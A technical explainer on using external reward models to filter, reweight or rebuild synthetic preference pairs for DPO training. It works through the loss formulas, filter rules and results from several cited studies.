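# Filtering and reweighting synthetic preference data with an external reward model

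## Synthetic preference data and the reason for a second model

Preference tuning is a late stage of training a language model. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on comparisons. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). People supplied the labels in early work, but human labelling is slow and expensive at the scale that training needs, so developers now often have a language model write the answers, supply the labels, or do both. The resulting pairs are synthetic preference data. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from the pairs is the student.

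Some synthetic labels are wrong. To find these errors, a developer can use another model, called a reward model, to give each answer a numerical score. If a label looks doubtful given the scores, the developer can drop the pair, swap which answer is marked as preferred, or reduce the pair's weight in training.

The source of labeling errors depends on how the labels are produced. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. In one, a model writes two answers and a second prompt asks a model which is better. Errors then arise in the comparison, especially when the model must weigh several qualities at once. Another method labels answers by their origin, with the developer either asking for one good and one bad answer or taking one from a strong model and one from a weak model. RMBoost's own method sets the label first and then asks for a second answer that is better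 or worse than the first. The last two methods skip the comparison, but they rely on the answers actually differing in quality as intended.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, Gallego (2024) trained a model to avoid flattery, using prompts in which a user pastes in a short argument, mentions having written it, and asks for feedback. The teacher, an open model named Mixtral, wrote a first answer. Further prompts had it criticise that answer and then rewrite it to be more objective. The rewritten answer became the chosen one and the original the rejected one.

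So far the label rests on the assumption that the rewriting worked, because nothing has compared the two answers. A reward model therefore scored each answer for objectivity. The student, a 10.7-billion-parameter model called SOLAR, was trained on both the pairs and the scores, using a weighted loss that Gallego calls refined DPO.

### From two scores to a loss

Most work in this area turns scores into preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Let s(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer A is better than answer B is then

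P(A ≻ B) = σ( s(x, A) − s(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the frank feedback scores 2.0 and the flattering feedback 0.5, the reward gap (chosen minus rejected) is 1.5, and the probability that the frank feedback is better is about 0.82. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a negative gap means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher, contrary to the label. Training a reward model on comparisons means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ of the reward gap over the dataset.

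The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the formula alone does not make a score of 2.0 good, or comparable with a 2.0 on another prompt. It also does not allow for ties, and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it combines every quality into one number, so safety and helpfulness have to trade off against each other.

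Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on pairs without a reward model in the training loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the older method, in which reinforcement learning raises the student's expected score while a penalty of strength β holds the student near a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting state. The best possible solution π* to that problem satisfies

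s(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives to answer y, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is a normalising term. Z(x) is very costly to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the student π in the place of π*, and the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r:

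loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ] ).

The two logarithms measure how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Before the first update, the student equals its frozen copy, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the frank answer from −42 to −40 and lowers that of the flattering one from −38 to −41, the bracket becomes 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid's input is 0.5 and its output is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

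If the label on this pair is reversed, and other pairs have already moved the student towards frankness by the same amount, the sigmoid receives −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. Reversing the label also changes the size of the update. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient is weighted by σ of the negated margin, which is 0.38 for the correct label and 0.62 for the reversed one. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the student's ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the data is clean, because the student has the most left to learn from those pairs, but when the data is noisy, a wrong label gains influence as the student gets better at the task.

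### Scalar reward models, prompted judges and the word "external"

Reward models come in two main forms. A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number, and it is trained on comparisons between responses. A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses, often after writing out its reasoning. If a scalar model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two of its scores converts directly into the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which is not true of a gap on a judge's ten-point scale.

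*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on grading websites, notes that an off-the-shelf judge needs no training data and has the abilities of a frontier model, while a scalar model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. Judges that compare two answers side by side are also affected by the order of the answers, so the study ran every comparison twice, swapping the sides the second time.

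Which type of reward model does better also depends on how difficult the case is. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that scalar models did better on the easy cases of a reward-model benchmark and reasoning judges did better on the hard ones. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model to answer either immediately or after reasoning. Averaged over three benchmarks, it scored 77.6 when answering immediately and 84.2 after reasoning. A scalar model of the same size, trained on about 20 million comparisons, reached 83.2, so a large amount of training data can make up most of the difference.

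*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Japanese model family whose developers publish the whole training process. The model about to undergo DPO served as its own teacher, writing four answers to each prompt. A prompted judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, graded each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best-graded answer became the chosen one and the worst-graded the rejected one. The team kept a pair only if the top grade was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the bottom grade, and discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Safety prompts used a 5-point scale and looser limits. About 155,000 pairs remained for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the larger model.

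This recipe uses the same grades to label each pair and to decide whether to keep it. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly prefers an answer by three points, the gap rule keeps the pair. The same model also wrote and graded most of the answers that the student imitated in the previous stage.

From here on, an external reward model means one that is neither the teacher nor the student. It has its own weights, but it may share a base model (the pretrained network from which each was built), training data or a developer with either of them. Not all tests under this heading meet that definition. In one of Gallego's three experiments, on role-playing prompts, Mixtral both wrote and scored the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how judges treat answers from other models of their own family. Judges from every family tested favored related models, and much of the effect was associated with the higher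 probability that a judge assigns to text from a related model. The study used a fixed evaluation panel in which no judge graded its own text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to training data, but its direction is reason enough to check whether a scorer is related to the models whose answers it scores.

### How a pair goes wrong

In the flattery example, the simplest fault is a failed revision. The teacher rewrites its feedback but leaves the praise in, so the student learns to prefer one flattering answer to another. Revisions also failed in Gallego's safety experiment, where around 18% of the revised answers still did not pass the safety check.

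A reversed label does more direct damage, because it trains the model toward the opposite of what the developer wants. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trace such labels to disagreement among annotators, biases of judge models, and surface cues such as length or confident wording. Reversals are hard to count, since the true preference is usually unknown. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found that an independent reward model agreed with the label in only 70–80% of pairs in four of five popular open datasets. But a disagreement alone does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong, and some of the pairs in dispute contain two nearly identical answers.

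A pair can be labelled correctly and still be bad because both answers are poor. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo reviewed 2,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset with human labels, and judged the order wrong in under 1% of them, yet the chosen answers were often dishonest or potentially harmful. For this reason, a labelling guide in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives annotators two options that the standard DPO data format doesn't allow: "Tie" for two answers of similarly high quality, and "Both Fail" for two with serious errors, such as invented citations.

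*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) explains why a bad chosen answer does more harm than a good rejected one. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so raising the probability of a bad answer takes probability away from the rest, whereas lowering that of a single good answer leaves many other good ones available. A reward gap cannot reveal that the chosen answer is bad, because it only compares the two answers. The LLM-jp-4 rule that the top grade must exceed 6 is meant to catch bad chosen answers, but it works only to the extent that the judge's grades mean the same thing from prompt to prompt.

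The last kind of fault lies in the prompt. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that depends on a variable y but never defines it. The right response is to point out the gap, and a pair whose chosen answer is a confident number teaches the model to make up answers. Reward models are weak on such cases. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general models and several specialist reward models on pairs where the answer had to rest on supplied documents. In some pairs the documents did not contain the answer, so the better response was to refuse. Most models scored only marginally above chance across the whole benchmark. One of the legal examples asks what sentence the accused received, which the documents do not give, and the rejected answer is "five years imprisonment". A reward model that has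 learnt to favour helpful-sounding text may well approve an answer that the teacher made up.

### The case for a separate scorer

Gallego's first argument for a second model is cost. If a teacher writes two answers of 400 tokens (word pieces) each and a 200-token critique, it generates 1,000 tokens per pair. The scorer reads both answers but writes only a few tokens for the grade. A developer can therefore run a cheap teacher locally and pay for a much stronger model only for scoring. The saving shrinks when the scorer is a reasoning judge, which, according to Wu and colleagues, may generate hundreds of tokens before its verdict.

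The argument also rests on DPO itself, whose loss takes the label as given and does not check whether the chosen answer is better. Any check has to come from outside the standard loss, though not necessarily from another model. Cho and colleagues use the student itself. Their method treats a strongly negative value of the margin that DPO computes as a sign of a reversed label and a value near the running average as a sign of a tie, and changes the loss for that pair accordingly. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against plain DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. However, the margin comes from a student that is training on the labels being checked, which is why the method first runs ordinary DPO for a warm-up period. If the errors are systematic, the student may have learnt them by the time the correction starts.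 An external model has at least not trained on these labels, unless its developer used the same data.

### The plain alternatives

A developer who can pay a stronger model to score answers could also pay it to write them. The usual objection is price. Several companies' licence terms also forbid using their models' outputs to train competitors, and these terms may still apply when the model only scores. The LLM-jp team rebuilt an entire filtered web corpus because a Llama model had graded sample documents for the original filter, although Llama had written none of the text.

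For the strongest students, a better teacher may not exist. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, avoided large-scale imitation of another model because they argued that it requires a stronger teacher and rarely surpasses one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a student that had reached this point and got worse when trained further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B. The team then paired each of those answers with one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, using labels based only on which model wrote each answer, without a judge. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding test, but fell from 77.9 to 75.9 on a test of instruction following. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model that reuses these pairs.

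This is the strongest alternative to scoring, because a large enough difference in ability between the two models makes reversed labels less likely without an extra scoring step. Its drawback, which accuracy tests do not show, is that the trained model picks up the stronger model's habits along with its abilities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined an Olmo 3 model whose preference data combined 125,000 such strong-against-weak pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone.

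Human labels are still the standard that synthetic labels are meant to match, and Shen and colleagues consider them less noisy than a language model's labels. But human labels are expensive, so they are used only for small datasets or to check samples. They also can't fix a pair in which both answers are poor, as the Anthropic-HH audit shows.

Finally, the developer can use the reward model for reinforcement learning on answers that the student generates during training. Morimura and colleagues found that poor answers in the dataset harm this older method less than they harm DPO. But it takes more computation, and training the student to raise its score will lead it to answers that the reward model overrates. A filter only selects among existing answers, so Morimura and colleagues expect it to depend less on the reward model's accuracy. Developers can also combine DPO with reinforcement learning.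 The Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning after DPO, using automatic checks where a task allowed them and a judge elsewhere, and the instruction-following score, which had fallen to 75.9, rose to 88.2. The LLM-jp team stopped after DPO, so its results depend more on the quality of the pairs.

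## Rules for removing pairs

A filter uses the reward model's scores to decide whether to keep or drop each pair. Filters differ mainly in which scores they compare. The agreement filter keeps a pair if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. A chosen-quality filter ignores the rejected answer and keeps the pair if the chosen answer reaches a fixed score. Filtered DPO, the method of Morimura and colleagues, has the student answer the same prompt and drops the pair if this new answer scores higher than the chosen one. A developer can also discard the original labels, pool all the answers to a prompt, and build a new pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

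The table below applies these rules to six invented pairs. All the scores come from the same reward model, and the chosen-quality filter has a threshold of 1.0.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Student's answer | Agreement filter | Chosen-quality filter | Filtered DPO | New pair: best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | keep | keep | keep | 2.0 against −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | drop | drop | drop | 1.8 against 0.4 |
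| 3 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.2 | keep | drop | drop | 0.2 against −2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | drop | keep | keep | 1.9 against 0.8 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | keep | drop | keep | −0.2 against −1.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | keep | keep | drop | 1.7 against 0.4 |

Only pair 1 passes all three filters. Pair 3 has two bad answers in the right order, so the agreement filter keeps it. Pair 4 has two good answers and a doubtful label, and it passes both filters that don't use the rejected answer. Pair 5 comes from a hard prompt on which every answer scores low. The fixed threshold removes it, although its chosen answer is the best of the three. In pair 6, the chosen answer is decent, but the student can already do better. Rebuilding keeps all six prompts and changes four pairs. In pair 2, it effectively swaps the label.

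### The agreement filter

Djuhera and colleagues found that 20–30% of the labels in four open datasets conflicted with the scores of FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They also trained students with and without the conflicting pairs. For a student based on Llama 3.1 8B, removing these pairs raised the average over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five datasets in the study. On TuluDPO, the strongest of the five, DPO on the unfiltered data raised the average from 50.09 to 53.96. Filtering raised it to 54.94, which increased the gain from DPO by about a quarter with fewer training pairs. The largest improvement on that dataset was in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which rose from 56.78 to 61.31. A few other scores fell slightly. A Qwen student also improved on almost all benchmarks.

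In the same paper, the agreement filter did less well when it was the only filter applied to all five datasets pooled together. The Llama student averaged 51.74, below the 53.96 it reached with unfiltered TuluDPO, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 13.82 instead of 22.66. The filter had helped on each dataset separately, so the drop probably came from adding the weaker datasets to the pool. The agreement filter cannot remove pairs that are correctly ordered but teach the student little. One of the datasets, for example, contains many pairs of functionally identical programs in which the chosen one merely has added comments.

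By contrast, *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) found that judges trained on model-written reasoning ending in a verdict were better when trained on the full set than on aggressively filtered data. Developers usually discard examples whose verdict contradicts the human label, which is an agreement filter with a human as the checker. These models were learning to write judgements, not to prefer one answer over another, so the result does not carry over directly to DPO. It is still a reason to train once on the unfiltered data before assuming that a filter helps.

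### Filtering on the chosen answer alone

Pair 3 in the table is a reason to look at the chosen answer by itself. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chosen answer's quality matters. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort five answers per prompt into tiers (best, high, medium, low and worst), then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on different combinations of tiers. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. Length control corrects for judges' tendency to favor long answers.

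On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected answer was always the worst one, moving the chosen answer from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, moving the rejected answer up by the same number of tiers, from worst to high, lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. Among datasets with nearly the same average reward gap, using better answers on both sides raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

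Other measures changed less. Accuracy on school mathematics went from 79.3% to 80.4% between the low and best tiers, with a dip in between. On a second set of prompts, from Open Assistant 2, every student followed instructions less accurately after DPO than before it. A single reward model defined all the tiers, so "quality" here means quality as scored by that model.

Pan and colleagues support the experiments with a formula for the student that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_c be the distribution of chosen answers in the data and π_r that of rejected answers. If the two are independent, the ideal student satisfies

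π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) )^(1/β).

With β = 1 and rejected answers drawn from the reference model, π_r cancels π_ref and the student reproduces the chosen answers exactly, whether they are good or bad. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 2^10, or about 1,000.

π_c and π_r enter the formula in the same way, so the conclusion that the chosen side matters more also depends on the observation that many changes to the rejected answers have little effect. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in text that almost never appears among the chosen answers, the student avoids that text in both cases. In a second experiment that fits this account, the team kept the best answers as chosen and had the student write the rejected ones during training. DPO reached a win rate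 of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for imitating the chosen answers alone.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because scores are not necessarily comparable from one prompt to another, so a single cutoff may also select among the prompts. Djuhera and colleagues encountered this problem with their mixture, UltraMix. They first applied the agreement filter and dropped badly written and very easy prompts. They then removed the pairs whose chosen answer scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the bottom 80% for a large code dataset. Scores tended to be higher on harder and better-written prompts. Compared with TuluDPO, the source of most of the remaining data, the share of information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% to 28.5%, and the share of reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%.

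The Llama student trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.16, barely above unfiltered TuluDPO. Adding back about 20,000 pairs, chosen to restore the neglected kinds of task, raised the average to 56.04, and the final dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. A developer who filters on scores should therefore compare the mix of tasks before and after filtering. Without the agreement filter, the recipe reached 52.86, so the filter contributed, but most of the benefit depended on combining it with the other steps.

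### Filtered DPO

Filtered DPO needs no fixed threshold, because it compares two answers to the same prompt. The procedure of Morimura and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on example answers.
2. Train a reward model on the preference pairs.
3. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), have the student write one answer to every remaining prompt.
4. Score this answer and the chosen answer. Delete the pair if the student's answer scores higher.
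5. Train the student with DPO on the remaining pairs for one epoch, then go back to step 3.

A deleted pair never returns. As the student improves, its answers score higher, so more of the chosen answers fail the comparison. A pair can also fail by chance, since the student writes only one answer each time. If a chosen answer outscores 80% of the answers the student might write, the pair passes one check with probability 0.8, but it passes five checks with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, even if the student does not improve. In the experiments, the number of remaining pairs shrank roughly exponentially.

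This reward model is only partly external, since Morimura and colleagues trained it on the same pairs as the student, and both came from the Pythia family of base models. If the labels contain a systematic error, both models learn it.

#### Why a bad chosen answer may do more harm

The method rests on the claim that a bad chosen answer does more damage than a good rejected one. Besides the general argument that probabilities sum to one, Morimura and colleagues offer a calculation. A small training step changes an answer's probability by roughly that probability times the change in its logarithm. Assume that the gradients of the two log-probabilities have the same length and are at right angles to each other. A DPO step then raises log π(y_c) and lowers log π(y_r) by the same amount, so the probabilities themselves change in the ratio

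|change in π(y_c)| / |change in π(y_r)| ≈ π(y_c) / π(y_r).

When the student assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, the chosen answer's probability moves further. In the flattery example from the previous section, the frank answer (chosen) had a log-probability of −42 before training and the flattering one (rejected) had −38. The ratio of chosen to rejected probability was e^(−4), or about 0.02, so the rejected answer's probability moves more at first. After training, the log-probabilities were −40 and −41, and the ratio was e, or about 2.7. Morimura and colleagues note that the ratio generally rises above 1 as DPO proceeds. However, a long chosen answer can remain far less probable than a short rejected one throughout training.

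They call the two assumptions about the gradients strong, but found that both roughly held on 16 continuations that GPT-2 Large wrote for a single open-ended prompt. Two answers to the same specific question may share much more text than free continuations do, so their gradients could overlap. Pan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the claim because they vary the two sides separately on a much larger model.

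#### What the experiments found

The main tests used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and student models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A separate public reward model, used in place of human preferences, labelled the pairs and graded the trained students. For the low-quality data, the student wrote two answers and the better one was marked as chosen. For the high-quality data, it wrote 16 answers; the best was marked as chosen and a random one of the others as rejected. The mixed data was half of each.

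The same model labelled the data and graded the results, so no label contradicted that model's scoring. The experiments therefore test the effect of poor answers, not the effect of wrong labels.

The team first compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the older method, using the 160-million-parameter student. DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while PPO did about equally well on both. Overall, PPO scored about the same as DPO. Filtered DPO on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data, averaged over five runs, when the student had 1.4 billion parameters and the reward model had 160 million. The smaller student gained 4.1% (standard error 1.9) even when all the data was low quality.

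The next test used Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues split into helpfulness and harmlessness parts. A quarter of the answers came from the original dataset, and a 2.8-billion-parameter student wrote the rest. GPT-4o then compared each trained student with the same student before DPO.

| Dataset | Method | Win rate, GPT-4o as judge | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | DPO | 0.543 | 1.42 |
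| Helpful | Filtered DPO | 0.628 | 1.94 |
| Harmless | DPO | 0.891 | 2.66 |
| Harmless | Filtered DPO | 0.944 | 3.20 |

These scores are averages over three runs. When half of the answers came from the original dataset, filtered DPO's gain over DPO was smaller on helpfulness (0.602 against 0.575) and larger on harmlessness (0.955 against 0.856). In a small blind test with 50 prompts from each part of the dataset, two human annotators preferred filtered DPO to DPO in 66% of judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Filtered DPO ran for twice as many epochs, but each epoch got shorter as the dataset shrank, and a run took about 2.5 days against 2.8 for DPO.

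With the 160-million-parameter student, the team tried reward models of 14, 70 and 160 million parameters, and the smaller ones produced better students. Earlier studies had found that larger reward models helped. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy, but one possible explanation is overfitting. The reward model scores the same chosen answers it was trained on, and a larger model can memorise more of them and then overrate them. The result is no reason to prefer a small external reward model, because it comes from very small models and a reward model trained on the data it filters.

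The team also tried deleting a pair only if the student's answer won by some margin. This made the deletions more accurate but left more bad pairs in the data, and the students did best with no margin. The share of bad pairs that the filter found also fell from epoch to epoch. The reward model does not change during training, so the chosen answers that it overrates pass every check and make up a growing part of what remains.

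The paper dates from 2024, and all of these models are small by current standards. It shows that the rule can repair a dataset in which many chosen answers are poor, but it does not test the rule on a modern student with a strong, independently trained reward model.

### Rebuilding pairs from many samples

The filters so far can only choose among existing pairs. A developer who can generate more answers can also build new pairs, using the reward model to pick the best and worst of N answers to each prompt, as the LLM-jp team's judge did with four. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this method to produce training data for reward models. They used a preference model trained on human comparisons to pick the best and worst of 64 answers, then trained a new reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together.

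They also give a guarantee for the labels. Suppose the preference model's probability for any pair is off by at most ε. Given enough samples, the pool contains a pair whose true order is certain, and the model gives that order a probability of at least 1 − ε. The selected pair has the highest probability in the pool, so its probability is also at least 1 − ε, and its label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With an ε of 0.1, each selected label is at least 80% likely to be correct. With an ε of 0.25, the guarantee falls to 50%, the same as labeling at random.

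A preference model can be accurate on average and still badly misjudge a few unusual answers, and choosing the answers with the highest and lowest scores tends to select those mistakes. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples.

Their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts show why the number of samples matters. A reward model trained on half of the human data predicted 70.9% of held-out human preferences. Adding synthetic pairs with N = 2, where the model labels the two answers it receives, lowered accuracy to 70.2%. Pairing the best of many answers with a random one lowered it to 69.5%, while pairing the best with the worst raised it to 72.5%. This gain matched or exceeded the gain from adding the same number of human comparisons.

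Removing the synthetic pairs with the least confident labels helped further, but in an earlier study, the same kind of filter on human-labelled summaries made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that a human judgement on a close pair still carries information, unlike a weaker model's guess.

Drawing more samples per prompt does not always improve students trained with DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples, N, from 5 to 200 for four students from the Llama and Mistral families, always using the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. Results on AlpacaEval 2 stalled or fell. The pairs with the most extreme answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best students, which suggests overfitting.

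Their remedy is to pick the chosen answer from all N samples but the rejected one from only five of them, so that the chosen answer improves as N grows but the rejected one does not get worse. With 400 samples per prompt, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 42.0% to 49.1%. However, earlier researchers had reported 48.2% for the same model with the usual method and only five samples. Most of the improvement therefore undoes the harm from oversampling, and the remedy requires generating 80 times as many samples.

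*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. As the number of samples, N, grows, the chosen answers concentrate at the top of the range. The chance that the best sample is in the top tenth of all possible answers is 19% with two samples and 81% with 16. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair move further apart, which makes the comparison easier to learn from, but the data contains fewer comparisons between middling answers, so a model trained on it learns less about them.

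Which effect dominates depends on the number of pairs. In a simulation with few pairs, a large N gave more accurate reward models. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was better than N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the open model Skywork-Reward-V2 standing in for the true preference, 8,192 pairs at N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at N = 16 but needed only half as many generated answers. A developer with a cheap automatic scorer may therefore do better with more prompts and fewer samples for each.

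This seems to contradict the finding of Pace and colleagues that N = 2 does harm, but the two studies make different assumptions about the scorer. Pukdee and colleagues assume that it always identifies the better answer, so a close pair is as reliable as any other. Pace and colleagues used a model that was right on about 72% of human comparisons, and its errors are likely to be concentrated in close pairs. With a real reward model, a moderate N mainly avoids comparisons that the model cannot judge. It protects less against a bias that the model applies to every answer, because the search then selects for that bias.

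*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (April 2026) describes training on model-written answers that each receive a score and an evaluation report. The pipeline first discards malformed answers and reports. It then pairs the highest-scoring answer, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected, and drops the pair if the scores are equal or the answers differ in length by more than 100 words. The length rule limits how much the student can learn to simply write longer answers. The rule on equal scores doesn't remove pairs whose scores differ by even the smallest step on the scale.

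## How large the reward gap should be

The agreement filter requires only that the reward gap be positive, while a gap filter sets a narrower range. Most developers raise the lower limit. The LLM-jp team, for example, required a difference of two points on a ten-point scale. Some developers instead set an upper limit and discard the pairs with the widest gaps. Experiments support both choices.

Suppose the frank feedback from the earlier example outscores the flattering feedback by four points. The label is probably right, but the student may already rank the two answers correctly, or the flattering one may be so crude that the student would never write it. If the gap is only 0.1, the answers may differ in a subtle way worth learning, or the label may be no better than chance. Standard DPO does not distinguish these cases by itself. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning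 Language Models with General Preferences* that every pair has the same weight at the first update, whatever its reward gap.

### Cleaner labels, fewer pairs

If the reward model is well calibrated, σ of the gap is the probability that the label is correct. In that case, if gaps are spread evenly within each range, about 62% of pairs with gaps between 0 and 1 have correct labels, and about 81% of those with gaps between 1 and 2. Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 2 therefore discards roughly four correct labels for every wrong one. That may still be worth doing if wrong labels are very harmful or pairs are plentiful, but each further increase removes fewer wrong labels per pair discarded.

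Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a formal argument for large gaps. A dataset usually records one verdict per pair, although repeated judgements of the same pair would often be split. Let Δ be the reward gap and p the probability that the chosen answer would win a fresh comparison. Training on many verdicts would give a loss of −[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)], while training on the single recorded verdict gives −log σ(Δ). The two differ by (1 − p)Δ. Squaring this and averaging over the dataset, the paper arrives at

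mean squared error = [ Var(p) + (1 − E(p))² ] · E(Δ²).

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, which is why large, consistent gaps are preferred. But the second factor grows with the gaps. Splitting the average into two factors also requires them to be uncorrelated, although p is computed from Δ. For a single pair with p = σ(Δ), the squared error is zero at a gap of zero, peaks at a gap near 1.3, and then declines. The conclusion that gaps should be large and consistent is better supported for gradients, which determine the update. The error in the gradient with respect to Δ is 1 − p, which falls steadily from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of 2.

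The paper's annotation experiment is easier to accept. It had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic-HH 12 times each and sorted them into fifths by reward gap. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% and agreed with the human label less than 50% of the time.

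Lin and colleagues also report that selecting pairs with large reward gaps improved reward models and the students trained with them, including those trained with DPO. One of their measures, calibrated accuracy, is the average probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives on test pairs, and it can rise simply because the scores spread further apart. Their filter uses the absolute gap, so unlike an agreement filter, it keeps a pair even when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher.

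*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used the average signed gap from ten reward models, whose sign shows whether the models on average agree with the label. The paper treats a low average as a possible sign of a wrong label. It also cautions that pairs with very large gaps may contain simple patterns, which a model trained on them may learn instead of features that generalize.

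### Comparing the gap with the student's own ranking

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for small gaps, but it measures the gap in DPO's implicit reward, not in an external model's reward. This implicit gap is β times the bracket in the DPO loss and is computed from the probabilities a language model gives to the two answers. When it is small, the model barely distinguishes the answers, so the pair produces a larger gradient.

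A pair can therefore have a large reward gap and a small implicit gap, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for exactly those pairs. In the theory behind DPO, the ideal student's implicit gap equals the reward gap. The difference between the two is then a measure of how much the student still has to learn from the pair:

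M = |reward gap| − |implicit gap|.

Before training, the implicit gap is zero for every pair, because the student and its reference model are identical. The team therefore replaces it with the difference between the two answers' average per-token log-probabilities. The team divides each term by its standard deviation and multiplies the student's term by a tuned weight, set to 1 or 2.5 in the selection tests.

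One of the paper's examples shows why the formula uses absolute values. A prompt asks what Zulu soldiers were called and instructs the model to reply "No answer" if the passage does not say. The passage does not say, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points higher than "No answer", so the wrong answer became the chosen one. The student's own gap was 5.5 in favor of "No answer". A signed difference gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the filter would have treated this mislabelled pair as especially valuable. Absolute values give 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the metric also ranks a pair low when the label is right and the student is confidently wrong, which is when a correct label should help most.

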